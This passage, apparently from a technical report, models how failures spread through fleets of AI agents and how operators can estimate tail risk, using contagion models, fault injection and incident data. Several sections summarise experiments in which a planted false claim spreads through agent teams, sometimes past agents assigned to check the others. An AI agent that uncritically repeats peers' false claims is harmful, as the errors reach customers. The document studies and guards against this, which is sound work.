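The dependence made the number of victims vary less here, but only because Niu and colleagues had deliberately given the agents different evidence. If all six had received 78% reliable evidence, the same rule would have made them all accept the report, while with 82% reliable evidence none would have accepted it. The experiment tested whether agents follow a displayed rule, so it provides little evidence about how easily they believe false reports in ordinary work.

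Giving agents different roles may not make them different enough. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) built teams from copies of one model and gave the copies roles such as security reviewer or hiring expert. As the agents saw one another's assessments, their scores moved closer together and became harder to change. In the hiring task, one biased agent passed its bias to the others, and the bias remained after the researchers removed that agent. Neither new random seeds nor a mixture of different models solved the problem.

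Customer-service agents probably fall between independent draws and a single draw. A misleading note about refunds may affect every agent handling a refund but none changing an address. The table shows that such intermediate cases are not necessarily safer. All three rows have p = 1%, an average q of 5% and a failure rate of 5.78%.

| How other agents react to a direct failure | Pairwise correlation | 20 or more fail | 50 or more fail |
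|---|---|---|---|
| Each fails independently with probability 5% | 0.056 | 2.8% of months | 0.00002% of months |
| One failure in ten is infectious; each other agent then fails with probability 50% | 0.42 | 9.5% | 6% |
| One failure in twenty is infectious; all other agents then fail | 0.84 | 4.9% | 4.9% |

In the middle row, a failure has to convince only about half the fleet, so such failures can be twice as common as those in the last row with the same average q. Pairwise correlation can distinguish the rows, which an estimate of the average q can't do, but a shared cause would raise the correlation in the same way.

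Two of the extensions described earlier can represent this dependence. Rullière and colleagues draw one value of q for all infections in a period, and Torri and colleagues let an infective failure reach every member of the group that isn't immune. The last row of the table shows the Torri model with no immunity. For agents that share a base model, either extension is a more plausible starting point than assuming independent infections.

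### What happens when infected agents infect others

In the original model, every infection stops after one step. This assumption suits a company default better than a wrong message, which an infected agent may repeat in its own work. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) traced how a false and a true account spread through groups of agents. By the third round, agents that had only the false account had received it through 2.66 steps on average, compared with 1.33 for agents that had only the true account. Xie and colleagues found that the planted error eventually reached every agent in five of the six software frameworks they tested, including some in which one agent was assigned to check the others' work.

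Epidemiologists describe such chains with a reproduction number, the average number of others that one case infects when everyone else is still healthy. In a fleet where any agent can infect any other, it is

R = (n − 1) · q

If R is below 1, chains tend to die out. If R is above 1, a single failure can spread until few healthy agents remain. For 100 agents and q = 5%, R is 4.95. One direct failure infects about five agents, those five infect about 21 more, and the next two rounds infect nearly all the rest. This is why unlimited chains would raise the chance of 50 or more failures in a month from 2 in 10 million to about 63%.

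But if an operator sees a failure rate of 5.8%, q = 5% fits only under the one-step rule, because with unlimited chains it would give a rate of about 63%. If infections can continue, some failures that the one-step model attributes to the original agent came from later links in the chain, so the operator has to estimate q again.

With p still at 1%, q must fall to about 0.95% to keep the failure rate at 5.8%. Each failed agent then infects slightly fewer than one other on average, so R is just below 1. The chance of 50 or more failures is roughly 1 in 400, far below 63% but still more than 10,000 times the one-step figure. Because R is so close to 1, a small error in q could greatly change the results. If q were 2%, about 80 agents would fail in slightly more than half of all months. A one-percentage-point error in q would hardly matter in the original model, where it changes the average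 number of victims per direct failure by about one.

These chain calculations assume that each new exposure gives the infection a fresh chance. But an agent that has rejected a false claim once might reject it every time. Suppose 5 agents in 100 would accept a certain false claim and the other 95 never would. If the first failed agent reaches everyone, those five fail at once, and no one else fails when they repeat the claim. The one-step rule then gives the right total even though infected agents pass the claim on.

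The experiments only partly settle which assumption is better. Niu and colleagues asked each agent only once, so they couldn't see whether agents that resist at first give in after being asked repeatedly. In Xie and colleagues' fully connected teams, an agent with one infected neighbour had a fitted 63% probability of resisting for a single round. If each round is a new chance of infection, the probability of resisting for five rounds is only 10%. By the end of these runs, the fitted share of agents with the error was 98%, and few agents had recovered. This favours the assumption that each round is a new chance of infection, at least when the error is a plausible claim that agents have no easy way to check.

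q also depends on the length of the period. A month of customer service contains many more exchanges than a short experiment, so an infection probability per round can't be used directly as a monthly q. Suspending the first failed agent may not end the episode, since others may already be repeating its error. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) found in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* that a consensus among agents was far harder to remove than to establish.

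### When some agents matter more than others

How far a failure spreads also depends on the position of the agent that fails, which a single q cannot represent. In two frameworks with a central agent that directs the others, Xie and colleagues planted an error either in that agent or in one of the workers. An error in the central agent reached the whole team. An error in a worker reached 9.7% of the team in one framework and 15.9% in the other, because it could spread only if the central agent adopted it first.

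Suppose one of the 100 customer-service agents is a supervisor whose instructions all the others follow, so if it fails directly, they all fail. If every other infection has a probability of about 4%, the average q across all pairs is still 5%, and the overall failure rate stays very close to 5.8%. But the supervisor fails directly in one month out of 100, so the chance of 50 or more failures in a month is at least 1%, compared with 2 in 10 million when every pair has the same q. A test that picks an agent at random has only a 1 in 100 chance of picking the supervisor.

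Yu and colleagues tested more directly whether one number can describe how errors spread. They measured how strongly an error at the start of a team's work changed the team's final output, and tried to predict this effect for new questions. One method multiplied the size of the original error by a single fitted number. Another, REPA, measured how each agent changed the errors it received and combined these measurements along the connections between agents. Across test conditions, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.04 to 0.27 for the single number and 0.83 to 0.85 for REPA.

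REPA's advantage was much smaller in predicting the exact size of the effects. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 to 0.29 for the single number. The scores measure how much the content of the answers changed, so they can't serve as failure probabilities in a tail estimate. Still, the result suggests that a map of which agents read whose output is more useful than a very precise average q.

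The map also helps with the earlier problem of how q changes when a fleet grows. In Niu and colleagues' model, adding links between agents raises the reproduction number if every link carries the same amount of traffic. If each agent instead divides a fixed amount of communication among its contacts, they prove that the reproduction number doesn't depend on how many contacts it has. An operator who doubles the fleet should therefore check whether each agent now sends twice as many messages or spreads the same number across more contacts. In the second case, q for each pair should fall by about half.

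### When one bad input is not enough

Agents may also need to hear a false claim from several others before they accept it. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested this by giving models the answers of seven peers and varying how many were wrong. When all seven were wrong, the smallest models, with up to 4 billion parameters, went along with the wrong answer 28% of the time. The last column shows the Davis-Lo rule's predictions using an infection probability of about 4.5% per wrong peer, which matches that 28% rate.

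| Wrong peers out of seven | Small models that adopted the wrong answer | Prediction with q = 4.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 27.8% | 27.8% |
| 6 | 29.2% | 24.4% |
| 5 | 25.2% | 20.8% |
| 4 | 15.2% | 17.0% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 13.0% |

The measured curve is almost flat while the wrong answer has a clear majority, then drops steeply once the wrong answer is outnumbered. The Davis-Lo rule overestimates the influence of three wrong peers by a factor of nearly four. Models with at least 27 billion parameters adopted the wrong answer much less often, 7.1% of the time with seven wrong peers and 0.3% with three. Replacing a small base model with a larger one could therefore lower q for every agent in the fleet at once.

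Banerjee and Moghaddas also found an S-shaped curve when they measured how an agent's chance of adopting a claim rises with the number of peers that endorse it. The threshold depended on the claim's plausibility, the reliability of its source and the agent's own disposition. An absurd claim may therefore need many more supporters than a plausible one, which is another reason not to expect a single q for all failures.

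A threshold makes the fleet safer when failures are few. In the previous section, when a shared cause raised p to 10% for a month, the chance of losing half the fleet was 36% with q = 5%. If an agent failed only after two infections, that chance would be below 1 in 1,000.

The protection disappears when a shared cause makes most of the agents fail. If a bad update makes 60 of 100 agents give the same wrong answer, the other 40 may follow. The fleet's structure can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Banerjee and Moghaddas found that claims spread further in networks of tight clusters than in random ones, presumably because the members of a cluster receive the same claim from several neighbours. An operator who organises agents into close-knit teams to contain failures could therefore make it easier for a false claim to spread, unless the teams are completely isolated from one another.

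## Estimating the parameters from incidents and experiments

The 100-agent example has so far assumed p = 1% and q = 5%, but a real operator can't observe either number directly. The operator has to estimate both from how many agents ran each month and how many of them failed.

### Counting agents and failures

The operator first needs a denominator, the number of agents that could have failed. One agent running for one month is an agent-month, so 100 agents give 2,400 agent-months in two years. An agent that ran for ten days shouldn't count as a full agent-month, and one that received no requests shouldn't count at all. The operator also needs to label each agent-month with its base model and version, since a new version can change both p and q. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* recommends a fleet register that lists the models, prompts, tools and credentials that agents share.

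The operator then counts the agents that failed each month. Some failures are easy to miss because an agent can produce a plausible wrong answer without any error message. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied disturbed messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs. Among failures with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of a problem. When part of a message's content was missing, the share was 76.2%.

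Missed failures distort the estimated probability of large failures as well as the estimated failure rate. If the operator in the example misses half of all failures at random, the measured failure rate falls by half and the measured correlation by about half. The fitted p hardly changes, but the fitted q drops from 5% to about 2%, so large failures look far rarer than they are.

### From counts to p and q

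Suppose the fleet has 139 failures in 24 months. Mori gives estimators that need only the number of failures L_t and the number of agents n_t in each month t:

m = Σ L_t / Σ n_t

P(both fail) = Σ L_t(L_t − 1) / Σ n_t(n_t − 1)

The failure rate here is 139/2,400, or 5.8%. Let L_t be the number of agents that fail in month t. If the sum of L_t(L_t − 1) is 1,524, the chance that two agents picked at random both fail in the same month is 1,524/237,600, or 0.64%. Together, these two figures give a correlation of 0.056. The operator can calculate it without knowing which agents failed together.

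To find the p and q that give these two figures, the operator picks a trial value of q, finds the p that produces the observed failure rate, and calculates the model's correlation. The operator then raises q if this correlation is lower than the observed one, or lowers q if it is higher, and repeats the calculation until the two match. Here the search ends at p = 1% and q = 5%. As a quick check, the correlation should be close to q when most failures are infections. If the observed correlation is zero or negative, the best match is q = 0.

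If the fleet grew while the data were being collected, estimation needs more care because the model's failure rate depends on fleet size. Mori calculates the model's figures at each period's actual size and averages them with the same weights as in the data. The operator can also fit the model by maximum likelihood, which uses all 24 monthly counts.

Both parameters need intervals. Failures cluster within months, so the sample is effectively 24 monthly totals, and the 95% interval for the failure rate is about 3.4% to 8.2%. A common mistake is to treat the 2,400 agent-months as independent, which gives an interval that is too narrow, 4.9% to 6.7%.

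To get 95% intervals for p and q, the operator can simulate many 24-month records from the fitted model, refit the model to each, and take the middle 95% of the estimates. A standard large-sample approximation for a maximum-likelihood fit gives intervals of roughly 0.6% to 1.6% for p and 3% to 7% for q. A record that leads the operator to overestimate p tends to lead them to underestimate q. Calculating these intervals assumes that the model is right, so they don't account for the possibility that something other than infection linked the failures.

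### A good match is not evidence of infection

The operator has fitted two parameters to two figures, so an exact match does not show that the model is correct. The same procedure suggested infection among Kohli's nine judges, who never communicated, and even a century of data on company defaults left the mechanism uncertain. To tell infection from a shared cause, an operator needs evidence about individual failures.

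The order of failures can rule out infection. If agent B failed before agent A, then A's failure didn't cause B's. But A failing first doesn't prove that it infected B, because operators often install an update on a few agents at a time, so a bad update can also make agents fail one after another.

A message or file that carries the fault from A to B is stronger evidence, especially if the fault is distinctive. If A writes a refund of $417.36 in a handover note and B pays exactly that amount to the wrong customer, coincidence is unlikely. To find such links, the operator must keep the messages. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that records model calls and messages between agents, along with their context. Even if the records show a link, B might have made a common mistake on its own, so the operator should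 rerun B's task with the message removed.

If the same fault appears in agents that never communicated, a shared cause is the likely explanation. An operator can test for this by isolating 20 agents that have the same base model and handle the same kinds of request as the rest. Over two years, this gives 480 agent-months of data. The isolated agents should have about five failures if infection explains the gap between the 1% monthly direct failure rate and the 5.8% overall rate, and about 28 if shared causes explain it.

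Failures that stop when the operator cuts the links between agents also point to infection, but operators are most likely to cut links after an unusually bad month, and the next month is usually better anyway. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* argues that separating the mechanisms requires deliberately varying which agents may contact which others, rather than collecting more data of the same kind. The operator could, for example, choose 12 of the 24 months at random and cut the links in those. The example fleet would then average about one failure a month with the links cut and 5.8 with them in place, a difference of about 2.7 standard errors.

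Cutting links can itself cause failures, because agents lose information they need. Of the 15,882 message faults that Zhou and colleagues successfully applied, 80.2% ended in a failed task. A fair test therefore has to give the separated agents the same information by a safe route, such as a file that only a human can edit.

### Using the times of failures

Monthly totals discard the exact time of each failure. A Hawkes process, also called a self-exciting process, uses these times. In a simple version, the expected rate of failures at time t is

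rate(t) = μ(t) + Σ α β e^(−β(t − t_i))

where the sum runs over all earlier failures, at times t_i. The baseline μ(t) is the rate of failures that no earlier failure triggered. Each failure raises the rate at once by αβ, and the effect then fades at a speed set by β. On average, one failure directly triggers α others. If α is 1 or more, the cascade can grow without limit.

In this model, triggered failures can trigger more failures, forming the chains that Davis and Lo excluded. If the baseline is constant, α is also the share of all failures that earlier failures triggered. In the example fleet, one failure in 5.8 is direct, so that share is about 0.83.

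The method needs the time each failure occurred, which may be well before anyone noticed it. It also needs records of which agents were running and when updates, attacks and busy periods took place, because these change the baseline and, if left out, can make it look as if failures triggered one another. Estimating α separately for pairs of agents that can't communicate is one way to catch this error. If the estimate is clearly positive, the baseline is missing a shared cause.

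Researchers already use Hawkes processes to model clustered cyberattacks, as *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (2026) notes. For AI agents, the evidence so far comes from errors within a single agent's work. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) fitted a Hawkes process to recorded sessions of coding agents and tested it on 78 further sessions with 52 errors. The timing of these errors was about 23,000 times as probable under the Hawkes model as under a similar model in which past errors have no effect, but the lower end of the 90% interval is a factor of only about 20. Yan and colleagues also call their error labels provisional and note that the recorded times may not be the times of detection.

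The result shows that past errors help predict later ones. A hard task could produce the same pattern by causing many errors in a row, and the test did not examine infection between agents.

### Inserting harmless faults

An operator can avoid many of these problems by causing the first failure deliberately. The operator sets up a copy of the fleet that serves no real customers and inserts a false but harmless statement into one agent's work, for example that a shop closes at 5:17 p.m. If other agents repeat this odd time, they almost certainly got it from the first agent. The share of the other agents that repeat it estimates q for that kind of fault.

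Each test needs a matching run without the fault, since some agents would have failed anyway. Yu and colleagues compared runs on the same question with the same model and team, changing only the inserted error. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a benchmark for tracing faults to their source, also pairs faulty and fault-free runs on the same input. It has 275 controlled runs across five agent systems.

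The operator must also check that the planned fault was delivered. Zhou and colleagues compared each original message with the delivered version, and excluded runs that had ended before the fault could take effect. Counting those runs as cases where agents resisted infection would make the estimate of q, the infection probability, too low.

The precision of the estimate of q depends on how the infections cluster. Suppose 100 insertions, each exposing 99 other agents, cause 495 infections, so that q is estimated at 5%. If every infection is independent, the 95% interval is 4.6% to 5.4%. If instead five insertions each infected all 99 other agents and the remaining 95 infected none, the total would be the same, but there would be only 100 independent results and the interval would be 1.6% to 11.3%. The operator should therefore record the number of victims for each insertion, which also shows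 how strongly infections cluster.

A value of q measured in the laboratory may not hold in deployment. Harmless faults may spread differently from costly ones, because an agent that repeats a false closing time might still refuse to pay a false refund. The way agents are connected also matters. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments with message faults, tasks succeeded 53.0% of the time in a flat arrangement that gave agents another route to the evidence, but only 3.3% of the time in a chain and 3.2% in a hierarchy. These are success rates for whole tasks, not values of q, but they show that a result from one arrangement can be a poor guide to another.

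Model updates are another reason to repeat the tests. Yu and colleagues fitted agents' responses to errors separately for each workflow and base model. A larger base model may be much better at resisting peers that are wrong, so after an update the old estimate of q is at best a starting point.

### How errors in q affect the tail

Small errors in q greatly change the estimated chance of many failures at once. At p = 1%, raising q from 5% to 8% increases the chance of 50 or more failures roughly 400-fold, from about 2 in 10 million to about 9 in 100,000, while the failure rate rises only from 5.8% to 8.5%.

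Knowing the failure rate exactly would not solve the problem. The first four rows of the table all have a failure rate of 5.8%.

| p | q | Failure rate | Months with 50 or more failures, per 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 3% | 5.8% | 0.015 |
| 1% | 5% | 5.8% | 2 |
| 0.75% | 7% | 5.8% | 36 |
| 0.67% | 8% | 5.8% | 100 |
| 1% | 8% | 8.5% | 860 |

The rough interval for q after two years was 3% to 7%. Over that range, the tail probability changes by a factor of more than 2,000, even with the failure rate held fixed and the model assumed to be correct. An insurer given only the figure of 2 in 10 million could not tell how uncertain it was.

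### What an empty record proves

The operator might instead try to estimate the tail directly, by counting months in which half the fleet failed. The likely count is zero. If the monthly probability of such a failure is x, the chance of seeing none in T months is (1 − x)^T, as long as the months are independent. The 95% upper bound is the x at which this chance falls to 5%:

x = 1 − 0.05^(1/T)

For 24 months, the bound is about 12%. Two years without a fleet-wide failure therefore can't rule out a rate of one about every nine months. The bad-update fleet, which loses half its agents about once in 200 months, would have an 89% chance of going 24 months without such a loss.

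The operator would need 880 months (about 73 years) without a fleet-wide failure to lower the bound to 0.34% a month, or about 4% a year. The base model would have changed many times by then.

Pooling records from many fleets improves the estimate only for causes that strike each fleet independently. Suppose 100 operators with similar fleets on the same base model each have 24 clean months. If the fleets never communicate, this gives 2,400 fleet-months of evidence about infection within a fleet, and the upper bound on the monthly probability of a large outbreak falls to about 0.12%. But a bad update to the base model could hit all 100 fleets in the same month, so the pooled record still contains only 24 months of evidence about bad updates.

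*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* notes that a fleet's whole history may contain only one fleet-wide event, or none. It recommends using expert judgement and stress assumptions, tested over a range of values, instead of a single fitted estimate. Such judgement can be accurate. Trout and colleagues report that insurers of early nuclear power put serious incidents at about one in 400 reactor-years, which later proved to be the right order of magnitude, while a contemporary government report put them at one in 20,000. The insurers had engineers who inspected the plants, so their estimate was an informed judgement rather than a guess.

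### What public incident data record

Public databases might supplement the short record of any one operator. The best known, the AI Incident Database, had received 5,866 submissions by the time of *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). The table draws on the comparison of five resources in *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026).

| Resource | What one record covers | Main things recorded |
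|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An incident linked to public reports | Harm, with optional further classifications |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | An incident or hazard found in grouped news reports | Harm, severity, people affected, place |
| AIAAIC | An incident or controversy | Risk, harm, sector, system, governance |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | A reclassified AI Incident Database record | Cause, type of risk, severity |
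| Agent Incident Registry | A disclosed event, campaign or vulnerability | How the agent failed, its controls, the outcome |

For a tail estimate, a database should record the base model, its version and the number of agents exposed. None of these is among the main items in the table. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which combines three datasets, does list "AI model properties" among their fields, but a researcher can't count on finding the base model's supplier. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, linked each one to the AI system's provider and deployer, and considered suppliers of components such as general-purpose models only in a separate check.

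The Agent Incident Registry is the closest to what an operator needs because it covers agents specifically, with 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to 2026. It has a code for faults that cascade across agents or a fleet. But an update that made 10,000 agents fail would be one record, just like a single agent's mistake. The registry also doesn't include how many agents were in use. Kumar and colleagues therefore say it can't supply failure rates.

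The number of reports can also change for reasons unrelated to risk. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that the number depends on how often systems fail, how many are in use and how readily people report failures. Researchers can rarely calculate a rate, but they can for self-driving cars in California, where companies must report both collisions and miles driven. Even for these cars, incidents took an average of 170 days to reach the AI Incident Database, which would make it harder to tell which failures happened in the same month.

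The detailed records are mostly private. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that outsiders can't examine the activity logs that developers hold. The third draft of the EU's code of practice committed developers to report a serious incident's root cause and the chain of events behind it, as far as they can reconstruct it. Such reports would help to distinguish infection from a shared cause, but Trout and colleagues expect much of the data reported under the EU's AI Act to be visible only to regulators. They also found that US plans for a centre to share information on AI security incidents had apparently stalled.

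Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database that combines public reports with their clients' private data. Their preliminary list of fields includes the base model, the product version, the start and end dates of each incident and any logs. The list would fill most of the gaps, but it has no field for the number of agents running when the incident occurred.

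## Comparing the tail with that of shared-cause models

Even if the operator knew the 100-agent fleet's exact monthly failure rate (5.78%) and pairwise failure correlation (0.056), the chance of losing at least half the fleet in a month could be 2 in 10 million or 1 in 290, depending on what links the failures.

### Four models that agree on every pair

The Davis-Lo model produces these two figures with p = 1% and q = 5%. Three mixture models can produce them without any infection.

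The first is the beta mixture, which draws a new failure probability each month from a beta distribution with parameters a and b. Its failure rate is a/(a + b) and its correlation is 1/(a + b + 1), so matching the fleet requires a = 0.98 and b = 15.9. The probability of h failures is then

P(L = h) = C(n, h) · B(h + a, n − h + b) / B(a, b)

where B is the beta function. Because a is so close to 1, the chance that the drawn probability exceeds x is roughly (1 − x)^15.9. That is about 3% for x = 20% and 1.6 in 100,000 for x = 50%. The chance of 50 or more failures is higher, about 5 in 100,000, because draws slightly below 50% are more common and sometimes lead to 50 failures by luck.

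The Vasicek model, which fitted company defaults better than Davis-Lo did, needs an asset correlation of 0.18. This is much larger than 0.056 because it is the correlation between the agents' underlying scores, and two correlated scores often fall on different sides of the failure threshold.

In the last model, a single event makes every agent fail. It happens in a given month with probability s, and in all other months each agent fails independently with probability r. The failure rate is s + (1 − s)r, and the covariance between two agents is s(1 − s)(1 − r)². Setting these equal to the fleet's values gives s = 0.34% and r = 5.5%. A month without the event practically never has 20 or more failures, so the probabilities of at least 20 failures, at least 50, and all 100 are each about 0.34%.

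| Model | No failures | 20 or more fail | 50 or more fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Lo | 37% of months | 2.8% | 0.00002% |
| Beta mixture | 14% | 3.7% | 0.005% |
| Vasicek | 11% | 3.7% | 0.02% |
| One event fells everyone | 0.4% | 0.34% | 0.34% |

The one-event model has by far the fewest months with 20 or more failures, but by far the most with 50 or more. This is because all four models have the same variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean of 5.8 failures. A month with 100 failures contributes 94² to that average and a month with 20 contributes only 14², so one total collapse adds as much variance as 44 months with 20 failures. Collapses account for about 85% of the one-event model's variance, which leaves little for moderately bad months. In the Davis-Lo model, the variance comes from quiet months and months with 10 to 30 failures, because more than 30 failures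 would require seven or more independent direct failures.

A risk manager who looked only at the 99% value at risk would judge the one-event model safest, although it has the largest expected shortfall. Its value at risk is 12 failures, compared with 23 for Davis-Lo and 26 for the beta mixture. Its expected shortfall is 59, compared with 27 and 31.

In all of these models, two given agents both fail in 0.64% of months. But three given agents all fail in 0.085% of months under Davis-Lo, 0.10% under the beta mixture and 0.36% under the one-event model. No amount of data on pairs can reveal that difference. HKUST similarly notes that, in mixture models, portfolios with the same average and correlation can have quite different losses.

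### How often every model fails

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) provides the most direct test of this problem on language models. Companies often send a question to several models and take a vote, or use a program called a router to choose the model most likely to be right. Neither method can select a correct answer if every model is wrong, so the share of questions that all the models get wrong limits the accuracy of any such system. Developers usually report the average pairwise correlation instead.

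Chen proves that for three or more models, the pairwise figures don't determine this share. Suppose three agents each fail half the time, and any two of them fail independently. If all three are independent, they fail together one time in eight. But suppose there are four equally likely cases, one in which all three fail and three in which a different agent fails alone. Each agent still fails half the time and each pair fails together a quarter of the time, so every correlation is still zero, but all three now fail together one time in four. If the four equally likely cases are instead that none fails or that exactly two do, the pairwise figures are the same, but all three never fail together.

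Chen gave 67 models from 21 providers the same competition mathematics questions from the MATH-500 benchmark. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the 330 questions that every model had answered, or 5.2%. A Gaussian model with one common factor (essentially the Vasicek model) predicted 2.1%. A version with a separate correlation for each pair of models predicted 2.3%, so the simple version's single correlation was not the main reason its prediction was too low. A Clayton copula, which links failures in a way that allows more extreme joint failures than a Gaussian model, predicted 2.6%.

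The gap between the observed share and the one-factor prediction grew with the number of models. The prediction was right for random pairs, because the one-factor model was fitted to pairs, but for all 67 models the observed share was about 2.5 times the prediction. Chen explains this with a common shock, the same mechanism as in the one-event model above. If some questions are too hard for every model, adding models can't reduce the share of questions that all of them get wrong below the share that are too hard for every model. Under a Gaussian model with a correlation below one, adding models reduces that share towards zero.

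Seventeen questions is a small sample for such a conclusion. The 95% interval for the 5.2% is 3.0% to 8.1%, and the 90% interval for the ratio is 1.7 to 3.4. An error in the answer key would also make it look as if every model had failed the question. The best model scored only 83.6%, which is low for a leading model of 2026 on this benchmark, so some of the 17 may be grading errors. Chen had already replaced one faulty grading program that got a model's accuracy wrong by 26 percentage points.

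Results on other questions partly support the finding. On harder mathematics questions, all 67 models were wrong on 13 of 298. In competitive programming, where answers were checked by running them, all 18 models failed 5 of 63 problems, about three times as many as predicted. On each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of these questions and had a panel of five models grade the replies, every model tested was wrong on the same 10. When there are options to choose from, at least one of many models will probably guess right, so multiple-choice benchmarks can hide joint failure.

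Chen also describes a mistake that an operator could easily repeat. An earlier version of the analysis put the ordinary correlation between right and wrong answers into the Gaussian formula, which needs the larger correlation between underlying scores. This lowered the prediction to 0.16% and made the models seem to fail together 32 times as often as expected. The same mistake in the 100-agent fleet, using 0.056 instead of 0.18 in the Vasicek formula, would lower the estimated chance of 50 or more failures from about 2 in 10,000 to about 2 in a billion.

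None of these percentages, like the figures for Kohli's nine judges, can be used directly in the fleet model, because they come from different models answering the same questions. The warning against calculating the probability of a mass failure from pairwise correlation still applies. The size of the error may differ, since a factor of 2.5 for an event that happens 5% of the time is little evidence about the error for events that happen once in thousands of months.

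### Common-cause models from nuclear safety

Reliability engineers have long used models that explicitly include a shared event. A nuclear plant has spare pumps and valves in case one fails, but a maintenance error can disable all of them at once. The simplest common-cause model, the beta-factor model, assumes that a fixed share of each component's failures comes from events that disable every component. The one-event fleet is a beta-factor model with a share of 0.34/5.78, or about 6%. HKUST presents a credit version in which each company has its own random shocks and an economy-wide shock brings down all companies at once.

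Few events disable everything, however. In Atwood (1980), in *Estimators for the Binomial Failure Rate Common Cause Model*, a shock instead gives every component the same chance of failing, and the components then fail or survive independently. Atwood credits the model to William Vesely of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. With n components, a shock makes exactly i of them fail with probability

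C(n, i) · c^i · (1 − c)^(n − i)

where c is each component's chance of failing in a shock. Components can also fail on their own between shocks. At c = 100%, the model reduces to the beta-factor model.

To estimate c, one might average the share of components that failed in each multiple failure. Atwood points out that this estimate is too high, because it leaves out shocks that caused one failure or none. For a fleet of 100 agents with c = 1%, the shocks that fell at least two agents fell 2.4 on average, so the simple estimate would be 2.4%. The remedy is to find the c at which the average size of a multiple failure in the model, counting only shocks with at least two failures, equals the observed average:

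average size = nc(1 − (1 − c)^(n − 1)) / (1 − (1 − c)^n − nc(1 − c)^(n − 1))

The bias matters for mild shocks but is negligible for severe ones, because a shock with c = 60% would almost never leave 99 of 100 agents unharmed.

Classifying the failures can be harder than the calculation. One plant reported that 96 control rods had failed to insert fully, possibly because oil had leaked past 96 independent piston seals. Atwood didn't believe the leaks were independent and assumed that the plant had missed a common cause. Dirt in a single valve is more ambiguous because it could be an isolated fault or a shock that happened to disable only one valve. An operator would have the same difficulty classifying the failure of a single agent on the day of an update.

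Nuclear engineers also had few events to learn from. For control rods in boiling water reactors, Atwood's interval for c ran from 0.4% to 4.4%, roughly a factor of ten. Kelly and Hemphill (1988), in *Estimation Techniques for Common Cause Failure Events*, tested the beta-factor, binomial failure rate and other estimators on simulated data as sparse as real plant data. An operator can run the same kind of test before trusting an estimate for agents. For the bad-update fleet, most simulated two-year records would contain no bad update, and a model fitted to one of those records would miss the risk of bad updates completely.

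Engineers later added a fourth parameter to the binomial failure rate model, the rate of "lethal" shocks that disable everything, because some systems withstand frequent minor shocks but can still suffer a rare total one. The incidents at base-model providers suggest a similar pattern for agents. Suppose a mild event makes 1% of the agents fail in half of all months, while one month in 200 brings an update that makes 60% fail. The average value of c over all events is 1.6%. A model with that single value would almost never produce 50 failures, although the true rate is about one month in 200, so mild and severe events need separate parameters.

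### The share of agents that an event hits

The parameter c has a larger effect on the tail than the correlation does. Suppose that in a month with a shared event each agent fails with probability c, that in other months each fails with a lower probability r, and that there is no infection. To match a failure rate m and a correlation ρ, the event must have probability

s = v / (v + (c − m)²), where v = ρ · m(1 − m)

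In the example fleet, v is 0.00305. All the fleets in the table have the same failure rate and correlation as the Davis-Lo fleet.

| Share hit (c) | Months with an event (s) | 20 or more fail | 50 or more fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13% | 7.1% | 3 in a trillion |
| 30% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 1 in a million |
| 40% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0.07% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 60% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 0.55% | 0.55% | 0.55% |
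| 100% | 0.34% | 0.34% | 0.34% |

Between c = 20% and c = 60%, the chance of losing half the fleet rises more than a billionfold. Above 60% it falls again because, at a fixed correlation, larger events must be rarer. The worst case for any loss threshold is therefore an event just large enough to exceed it reliably. An operator who can survive 40 failures but not 50 should worry most about events that hit a little over half the fleet.

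The Davis-Lo result of 2 in 10 million, for p = 1% and q = 5%, lies between the rows for 20% and 30%. The fleet therefore has about the same tail probability as one whose shared events hit about a quarter of the agents. Sharing a base model gives no reason to expect shared events to be limited to that fraction.

### Why a bigger fleet does not help

Sriram Nagaraj and Seung Jung Lee of the US Federal Reserve System show in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* what happens as a fleet grows. In their basic model, an agent's loss has a part of its own, with average μ, and an extra part d that every agent suffers whenever a common shock occurs. Let s be the probability of the shock, and consider the average loss per agent over the worst share w of all periods. If s is no larger than w, then as the number of agents increases this average approaches

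floor = μ + d · s/w

whereas the ordinary expected loss is only μ + d · s. The formula contains no fleet size, so adding agents doesn't dilute the shock. In their numerical example, μ is 0.15, d is 1, s is 3% and w is 5%. The expected loss is 0.18 and the floor is 0.75. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752.

For the bad-update fleet, the worst 0.5% of months are those with a bad update, so about 60% of the agents fail in them whether the fleet has 100 agents or 10,000. If failures were independent, an average of 13.5% of agents would fail in the worst 0.5% of months in a fleet of 100, but only about 6.5% in a fleet of 10,000.

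The argument is more convincing than the same work's assumption of a failure correlation near one, because a floor requires only a shock that can reach the whole fleet. The bad-update fleet has a floor of 60% even though its correlation is 0.027.

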